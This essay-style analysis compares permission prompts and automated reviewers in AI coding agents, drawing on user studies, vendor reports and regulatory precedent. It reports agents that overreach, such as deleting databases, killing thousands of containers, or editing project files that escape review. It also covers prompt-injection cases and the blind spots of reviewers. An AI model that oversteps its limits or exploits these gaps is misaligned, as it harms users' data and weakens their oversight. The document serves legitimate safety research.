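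However, Microsoft refused to let users exempt programs of their choice from prompts, a popular request since Vista's beta. According to Russinovich, the company feared that developers would then stop fixing their software, or would have their installers add it to the list of exemptions. Coding agents offer a similar exemption through allow rules. Once users routinely write a broad rule for a tool, its maker has little reason to reduce the access the tool needs.

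### Does the prospect of a prompt change what users ask for?

An agent's requests also depend on the user's instructions. If vague instructions lead to a string of requests that the user has to refuse, the user may learn to set limits in advance.

Such limits can greatly reduce overreach. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Removing the statement raised the rate of overreach from 0.0 to 17.1 percent for one model and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The effect was only about three percentage points in the main benchmark, which also varied several other features of the tasks. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) recorded no out-of-scope proposals in 384 reruns with explicit rules.

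It is less clear that prompts cause users to set limits. An engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that some practitioners set constraints before an agent starts. These people were adapting to what agents do and might have done the same without prompts.

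Prompts could even make users less careful. Someone who expects a prompt before any deletion may write "clean up the old branches" without adding that they mean only the local copies. The agent would then make more dangerous requests because the user was counting on being able to reject them. No study appears to have compared the instructions people write with and without prompts, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

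### A court that approves almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. Press reports in 2013 often cited an approval rate of more than 99 percent. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), replied in letters to senators that this figure covers only final applications, and that the government changes or withdraws many applications before that stage.

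The government normally submits a proposed application at least a week before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government what the judge is inclined to do. The government can add information, amend the request, ask for a hearing or drop the application, sometimes because it has learned that the judge won't approve it.

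In July, the court had just begun to count these changes. In October, Walton reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes, either to the government's information or to the powers granted, in 24.4 percent of matters submitted over three months. At that rate, the court would change about 244 of every 1,000 matters, while the official statistics would show fewer than 10 refusals.

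Walton cautioned that it can be a judgement call whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. CIO quotes the law professor Stephen Vladeck calling the data "practically useless" without more detail about what the court had objected to. A change might have narrowed the surveillance or only added a better justification for it.

The letters also provide little evidence of deterrence in the strict sense. When the court's staff object to a draft, the government has already made the request. Neither of Walton's figures includes requests that government lawyers never drafted because they knew a judge would object. The letters do show that an approval rate can miss most of a reviewer's influence if the reviewer sees drafts. Claude Code's plan mode similarly lets users review a proposed plan before the agent carries it out.

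### Agents don't learn from refusals as lawyers do

Software makers and government lawyers have reasons to anticipate objections. A software company hears from annoyed customers for as long as it sells the program. Government lawyers return to the same court, which keeps its staff's analysis and the judge's notes in case the lawyers ask to renew an authorisation. A weak application wastes their time and may make the next one harder to get approved.

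Permission prompts may not deter an agent from making risky requests, because it may neither remember past refusals nor have an incentive to avoid new ones. It usually starts a new session without knowing what the user refused in the last one, unless someone has saved a record. Within a session, an agent may respond to a refusal by finding another way to the same result, as the interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* observed.

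The agent's vendor could use refusals from past sessions to train its models to avoid such requests. The model would then make fewer of them even if it didn't expect a review. No vendor appears to have published evidence that human refusals have this effect. If they do, replacing prompts with an automated reviewer would remove a source of training data, and the effect might not be noticeable until later models are trained.

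### When prompts drive users to bypass mode

Prompts may deter dangerous requests, but frequent prompts also lead some users to turn them off. Suppose prompts cut dangerous requests from 100 to 10 in every 10,000, and users refuse half of those that remain. Suppose also that users do a quarter of their work in bypass mode, where the agent is undeterred. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in that mode. About 29 dangerous actions in 10,000 would then go ahead, 25 of them in bypass mode. An automated reviewer that deterred nothing would let the same number through if it blocked 71 percent of dangerous actions and nobody switched it off.

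Some users would choose bypass mode however rarely the agent asked for permission. Still, Anthropic reports that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it fits what OpenAI has reported about its own staff.

Users who turn off permission prompts can lose other protections too. Some expert users turned off User Account Control in Windows Vista even though the setting was hard to find. In Windows 7, according to Russinovich, turning it off also disabled a protective mode in Internet Explorer, so people who wanted fewer interruptions lost an unrelated defence. Codex users who choose full access similarly give up the sandbox along with the prompts.

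DeVaan reports that people found the Windows prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which could last up to a day. At the rate Amazon reported for Kiro, 100 tool calls would produce about 16 prompts, far above that threshold, though developers may tolerate more interruptions from a tool that is doing their work.

### How to measure deterrence

A Microsoft experiment offers little evidence on whether prompts deter risky requests. Half of a group of Windows 7 testers got the old setting, which prompted for every system change, and the other half got the new setting. Those with the old setting were nearly four times as likely to have a session with more than two prompts, yet DeVaan reports no meaningful difference in how many people got malware. He doesn't give the group sizes, and both groups still saw a prompt before installing most software. More importantly, software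 makers couldn't write a different program for each group, so the experiment couldn't show whether prompts had changed their behaviour.

Deterring an agent is easier to study, because researchers can control what it expects. They could give the same model the same tasks in the same product, and tell it in half the sessions that a user will review each action and in the other half that its actions will run automatically. They would use disposable copies of real projects and approve every request in both groups, so that only the expectation of review differed. Graders who didn't know which group a session belonged to would count the dangerous actions the agent proposed. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of unsafe tool calls, similarly ran every scenario under instructions that differed only in an added passage.

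The experiment would have to count proposed actions, because prompts can reduce the number of completed actions without deterring any proposals. Detecting a fall in the base rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take roughly 1,100 requests in each group, using the usual statistical standards and treating requests as independent. Detecting a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would take about 47,000 in each group. Researchers could use fewer requests if the tasks tempted agents to overreach, like those of Qu and colleagues, but the results might then apply less to everyday work.

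In another set of sessions, a user would refuse some requests to test whether the agent becomes more careful or just better at disguising risky actions. Researchers could also randomly assign developers to work with or without permission prompts and compare how they word their tasks. None of these short experiments would detect what a model had already learned from refusals in training. To measure that, a vendor would have to train two versions of a model, one with the refusals and one without.

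The most important comparison for the vendors' argument would be between agents that expect a person to review their requests and agents told to expect an automated reviewer. If both groups proposed equally few dangerous actions, a vendor could replace the prompts without losing the deterrent. If agents held back only when they expected a person, the prompts would be preventing more than vendors' current counts of refusals show.

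## Would fewer or clearer prompts be read?

If people approve dangerous commands because they don't read permission prompts, vendors could replace the prompts, show fewer of them, or write better ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues for improving the prompts rather than replacing them, on the grounds that "the solution to bad human participation is better human participation". It cites as a precedent the redesign of browser warnings, which persuaded more people to turn back.

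The paper's main reason for keeping people involved is that only the user has some of the information a reviewer needs. However capable a model is, it can't tell from the instruction "fix this bug" whether the user minds losing the test data. The paper also appeals to industry practice, but that argument is now weaker. As of April 2026, the paper found that none of 21 products relied on a model to check an agent's actions against the user's intent. Four months later, Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for most Claude Code plans.

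Users benefit from knowing what they want only if they notice when an agent is about to do something else. The case for fixing permission prompts therefore depends on whether people make better decisions when prompts are fewer or clearer.

### An experiment with fewer prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan compared three ways of asking for permission, using 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a simulated day as it sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants averaged about 11 minutes, and the assistant had no access to real accounts.

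One group of 34 people answered a prompt for every action. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that were overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask them, or never do it. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average.

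The people who answered every prompt blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, and those helped by the model blocked 53.9 percent. The group with its own rules blocked only 39.6 percent, including the actions its rules stopped automatically. The table shows how often each group approved the overreach it was asked about.

| Overreaching request | Asked about every action | Model handled some actions | Users wrote rules |
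|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
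| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group helped by the model is the cleanest test of asking less often, because the model removed eight harmless prompts and kept every prompt about overreach. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, versus about 8 in the group that answered all 18, but they approved slightly more overreach. The difference in approvals could be chance, and the extra time may only mean that the model had removed the easiest decisions. Still, the results show no sign that fewer prompts made people refuse more.

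The approval rate among people who wrote rules could be high partly because the prompts went to more permissive people. Someone who told the assistant never to read private information didn't get a prompt about it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 148 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group (60 percent) went ahead, still about 20 percentage points more than in the group that answered every prompt. Yan also recruited about half of this group after random assignment had ended, but the difference was just as large in the original random sample.

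It isn't clear why writing rules made people more permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants may then have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Some also changed their minds. Before the task, participants had said what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. When it later asked to do something a participant had said it should never do, the participant approved 24 out of 56 times.

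All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. Users may therefore not notice when a new design protects them less, and a vendor that relied on satisfaction surveys wouldn't notice either.

The experiment was too short to test the main argument for fewer prompts, which is that they prevent approval fatigue from building up over weeks. Fewer prompts might prevent the decline that Anthropic saw among its paid testers as sessions went on. But those testers approved most dangerous commands from the start, so fewer prompts would also have to undo habits people bring to the session.

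### Why did these participants refuse more than Anthropic's testers?

Yan's participants refused about 60 percent of overreach when they had to answer every prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. The two experiments differed in many ways, several of which would have made Yan's participants more likely to refuse.

First, the prompts described actions in plain language. Understanding "Read your private messages" takes no technical knowledge, while a tester who saw a shell command had to work out what it would do.

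Overreach was also common, making up 7 of the 18 requests, so participants soon had reason to expect more of it. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command, which would be 2 percent of the prompts in a 50-prompt session. If only one in 1,000 requests had been overreach, and Yan's participants had approved each kind of request at the same rate as in the study, they would have approved about 94 percent of all requests, close to Anthropic's published rates for Claude Code. But they might not have stayed as alert if overreach had been that rare.

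The participants' only task was to supervise the assistant. They had no code to finish, lost nothing by refusing a request, and had been told to answer carefully. Anthropic's testers, however, were trying to complete coding work, and each prompt interrupted it.

The questions before the task also gave participants a preview of six of the seven overreaching actions. They described buying an optional extra, posting publicly, deleting an old record, and reading financial accounts and private messages, each time as something the user hadn't asked for. The exception was the call to the airport, which only 4 of the 34 people who answered every prompt refused. This fits the idea that people learned from the preview what to refuse, but the call was also the first overreach they saw, and many people might welcome it.

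That call also shows that the experiments measured different things. Approving overreach isn't necessarily a mistake, and people may refuse a $25 lounge pass because they don't want one. The request most like a destructive command was to permanently delete a timesheet. Of the people who answered every prompt, 65 percent refused it, so the gap remains large even for a deletion.

The short session probably explains little, because Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands even early on. Existing studies don't separate the effects of the other differences. No published experiment appears to have varied how rare dangerous requests are while keeping the prompts the same, or to have given plain-language prompts to developers busy with their own work. Anthropic could test the wording by repeating its experiment and showing half the testers a description such as "permanently delete every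 file in your home directory" instead of the command.

### Stating effects instead of commands

Current permission prompts can make a simple request hard to read. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let the agent edit any file in the same way. A prompt that named the file and the change would have been easier to judge and less likely to lead to overly broad approval.

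*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

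Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four prompt designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but added a sentence connecting them, for example by explaining that an attachment came from the raw invoice data.

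| Prompt design | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This is the best evidence that clearer prompts can improve decisions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few participants the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to about 4 points more. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

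Even people who saw only the short description refused 45 percent of forbidden requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They also had nothing to do except review requests, half of which were bad, so clear wording is probably not the only reason Yan's participants refused so often. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and call for experiments that vary how common violations are.

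Stating the consequence improved decisions but doubled the median decision time compared with the short description. People also refused 14.2 percent of harmless requests instead of 8.3 percent, although that difference could be due to chance. If these rates held for a developer whose agent makes one forbidden request in 1,000, the clearer prompt would stop one more forbidden action for about every 3,250 requests. Over those requests, the developer would spend roughly 15 more hours reading prompts and refuse about 190 more harmless requests. That could be worthwhile to keep the agent from emptying the company's database, but few developers would read that carefully for a month to prevent a bad edit.

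A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. In a 12-person test, participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

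The study had only 12 participants, and they were checking answers to questions rather than deciding whether to allow an action. But the result suggests a risk with any prompt that summarises an action. A user who trusts a wrong or incomplete summary may be worse off than one who found the raw command confusing. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to its evidence, and say that a future study should show people incorrect summaries to see whether they notice.

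Software often can't state a command's effects in advance, because they depend on what a script does when it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* addresses this with YoloFS, a system that lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files. YoloFS records which files each command creates, changes or deletes, and leaves the originals untouched until the user accepts the changes. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, because reading a password, for example, can't be undone.

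The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In eight, Claude Code noticed the damage in the list of changes and reversed it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal and left it for the user to catch. In one of these, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the project's source code but assumed that this was part of deployment.

On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS reduced the number of times Claude Code needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. However, a script approved every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would read the prompts or the final list of changes. The design also protects only files on the user's computer, so it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted through a cloud provider's interface.

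### Marking permanent actions and asking only when stakes are high

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about both the kind of action and whether they could undo it. The researchers interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the permission questions, 69.2 percent said they were less likely to allow deletions than other actions, and 23.4 percent would never allow them. One interviewee, who recalled an agent asking to delete the whole C drive, prefers to do any necessary deletion by hand and keeps backups to recover from mistakes.

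The study recommends that prompts tell users whether they can reverse an action and how, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if they can't. This would help a developer distinguish deleting a file that is also in version control from deleting the only copy. But the study didn't test such a prompt. The closest evidence is Yan's request to "permanently delete" a timesheet. Among people who answered every prompt, 12 of 34 approved it, the same number as approved the $12 insurance. The word "permanently" didn't make them unusually cautious, although an old timesheet may not have seemed worth protecting.

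In the survey, 61.7 percent of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent said they would never give it administrator rights. Prompting only for such requests would match these stated limits. But Yan's participants approved many actions that they had ruled out minutes earlier, so stated limits may not predict what people approve when prompted.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how a product could ask only when the stakes are high. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. It always blocks some dangerous actions, always allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The paper offers no evidence about users and notes that poor classification will either frustrate them or let dangerous actions through.

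Any such filter limits what the user can catch. Yan built a classifier to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting, and tested it by simulating a rule against each category. The rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered. If a filter passed 86 percent of dangerous requests to the user, and the user refused 54 percent of those, as in the group helped by a model, about 46 percent would be stopped. That group still approved nearly half of the overreaching requests, even though seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, a far higher share than a real product is likely to achieve.

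Some users don't want fewer prompts: in the practitioner survey, 22.4 percent said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. The survey also found that 57.9 percent wanted audit logs or similar lasting records they could check later. But more information won't necessarily help, since 42.1 percent said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload. Any redesign that adds text to a prompt faces the same problem.

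### Approving a plan once

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, though many of these rejections are probably just requests for revisions. Users are also already thinking about the task when they review a plan, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt something else.

However, a plan can cover only what the agent expects to do. Suppose a developer approves a plan to fix a failing test, and the agent later decides to empty the database because it thinks old records are the cause. That step wasn't in the plan, so the software would need to detect the change and ask again. Even an accurate plan can mislead. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

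Another option is to place a few checks within the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who notice an error in an agent's work typically go back through its steps to find the mistake, correct it, and have the agent redo everything that followed. Less frequent checks leave more work to redo, but every check takes time even when nothing is wrong. They use a model to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

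In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time. This supports asking at well-chosen moments, but the test did not compare the checkpoints with asking before every action. Zhou and colleagues were also trying to save time on mistakes that people could correct. A checkpoint three steps after an agent has deleted a database would come too late, so permanent actions would still need their own prompts. No study appears to have measured whether people who approve a plan catch more dangerous actions than people who approve each step.

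### How regulators treat reviewers who routinely agree

A similar problem can arise in data protection law when a company uses software to decide who gets a loan or a job interview and has an employee sign off on each decision. If the employee always agrees, the company could conclude that the employee is unnecessary, but regulators may decide that the company has to make the review genuine.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that human involvement must be active and not a "rubber stamp". The reviewer needs real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority and competence to change it. In 2019, the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, but have to weigh and interpret it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance adds that reviewers must have suitable training and that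 occasional spot checks aren't enough.

A high agreement rate can still be lawful. A reviewer who considers every case and agrees with 97 percent of the recommendations could meet the ICO's test.

The law doesn't always require a company to repair the review, either. If human involvement isn't meaningful, the decision counts as solely automated, so the company must either improve the review or provide the stricter safeguards that apply to such decisions. It can't treat a token approval as human judgement. Chambers and Partners reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

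These rules cover only decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, as the law firm Wiggin explains. They would normally cover an agent that rejected job applicants, even if an employee clicked "allow" each time, but not a prompt to run a test or delete a file.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The Act treats excessive agreement as a foreseeable weakness that design and training should counteract. But Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess people's creditworthiness. A coding agent doesn't fall into that class merely because it can run dangerous commands.

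## Do the replacements for prompts catch more dangerous actions?

Automated reviewers block clearly dangerous commands far more often than people do, but they often allow an ordinary-looking action that breaks a limit the user never stated. Sandboxes don't judge requests, so they prevent harm only when an action reaches outside a boundary. Whether a user is safer without permission prompts therefore depends on which dangerous actions the agent tends to take and how carefully the user was reading the prompts.

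### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

When an agent in auto mode proposes a tool call, Claude Code first checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule still produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the call run. Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most powerful commands skip review. Auto mode therefore checks some commands that would have run without a prompt under manual approval.

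If no rule applies, Claude Code allows actions that only read files and most edits inside the project, because users can inspect and undo edits with version control. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

The reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, so that an attacker's instructions can't reach the reviewer directly. But without those results, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

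The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. The call runs if the model allows it. Otherwise, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The default list of blocked actions includes production migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course database. A user can lift many of these blocks but, according to Anthropic's documentation, must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not lift the block, but a message that also names the branch can.

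When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the reviewer doesn't return a usable answer, the action doesn't run.

Users can state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will treat them as reasons to block. But Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, so they can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Summer Yue suspects this happened when an agent deleted her email. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

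### How Codex and Kiro choose what to review

Codex runs any action its sandbox permits without review and sends requests to leave the sandbox to a reviewer. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

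OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that has more information than Anthropic's. It normally sees the results of tool calls and can run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But any hostile text in those results also reaches the reviewer. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

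Kiro sends a larger share of actions to its reviewer. During a week of use inside Amazon, permission rules settled about 700 of every 1,000 actions, and the reviewer handled the other 300. Roughly 291 of those 300 ran without a question to the user, six went to the user, and fewer than three were blocked. In the earlier sample of manual sessions, Kiro had prompted users about 158 times per 1,000 tool calls. These figures show a large drop in interruptions, but they don't measure safety, because Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

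### The vendors' own tests

Anthropic's March results show what each stage of its reviewer contributes.

| | Harmless calls refused (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks in every 10,000 calls, but it also causes the reviewer to miss about ten more of every 100 overreaching actions. Anthropic could have chosen a safer reviewer, though it would have blocked about one harmless call in 12.

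The 17 percent miss rate amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

Most blocks are probably mistakes, even with both stages. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 calls the reviewer blocks about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent usually just has to retry after a mistaken block, but it makes the number of blocks weak evidence of safety. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". At a false refusal rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless calls would also have about a 10 percent chance of including a block.

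Some blocks have mattered. In one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes in about 2,000 running containers and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors running training jobs. Anthropic says the reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

For its August announcement, Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were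 more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overreach cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the figure fell to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The score therefore depends partly on which actions the tester counts as dangerous. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company says it doesn't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

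Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its products with OpenAI's, and Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer accounts for little of Claude's strong result, because only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

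The Codex results are more informative about automated review. With full access, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded, more than three times the rate with the reviewer. But full access also turns off the sandbox, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

None of these tests measured how many of the same actions a person would have refused. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured this, and its reviewer blocked 89 percent of the planted commands.

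### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

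Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity. Unlike the experiment with testers, this comparison involved people doing their own work, with real consequences.

But the gap doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm, because users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have kept better backups or written clearer instructions. Auto mode also doesn't run with some older models, so the manual sessions may have included agents that made more mistakes. On the other hand, if people used auto mode for larger tasks that they left unattended, the comparison may understate how much the reviewer helped.

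The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions can also differ when the two modes are equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, the same as Anthropic's figures. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what triggered the flags.

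It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions produced a permission prompt. An action covered by a broad allow rule would have run without one, so its harm would be evidence against the allow rule, not evidence about whether users read their prompts.

A randomised trial would avoid these problems. Anthropic could randomly assign consenting users to manual or auto mode and grade a random sample of all their sessions. If serious harm occurred in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the trial would need about 45,000 sessions in each group to detect the difference reliably. A model could grade that many sessions, as one did in the original comparison.

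### Limits that only the user knows

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates than the vendors did when the user's request leaves its limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in simulated systems. The tasks were to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services and remove stored files. Each system contained some targets that the user had authorised and similar ones that belonged to someone else or lay outside the task.

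The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81 percent.

Many actions never reached the reviewer, which was part of the problem. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode doesn't review most edits inside a project. Such edits made up 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions. In most real systems, editing a local file wouldn't cancel somebody's job, so the simulation may exaggerate this gap. The gap would matter more in a project whose files directly control a live service.

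The reviewer also often misjudged the actions it examined. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions (70 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32 percent). In auto mode, Claude Code completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely, barely more than the 29.7 percent in bypass mode.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they built their tasks to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used a Claude model to label most of the actions, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

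*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* used the same 128 tasks in November 2026 to find out why reviewers miss so many overreaching actions. It covered newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and the coding agent Qwen Code, and labelled actions against a fixed answer key. The reviewers allowed 54 percent of overreaching actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. They also blocked 10 to 37 percent of authorised actions. No product's reviewer was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

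The main reason was missing information. Of 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

More capable models didn't solve this. In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger reviewer missed slightly more. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block. On a separate set of authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall either. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the reviewer also has the rule that colleagues' files are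 off limits.

The researchers then resubmitted the same actions to each reviewer, with and without the missing rules added to the requests. One rule limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named component.

| Reviewer | Overreach allowed, no stated rules | Overreach allowed, stated rules | Authorised actions blocked, no stated rules | Authorised actions blocked, stated rules |
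|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate without stated rules is higher here than the 54 percent recorded during the tasks because the reviewer doesn't always make the same decision about the same action. It judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a developer can't assume it will block an action it has blocked before.

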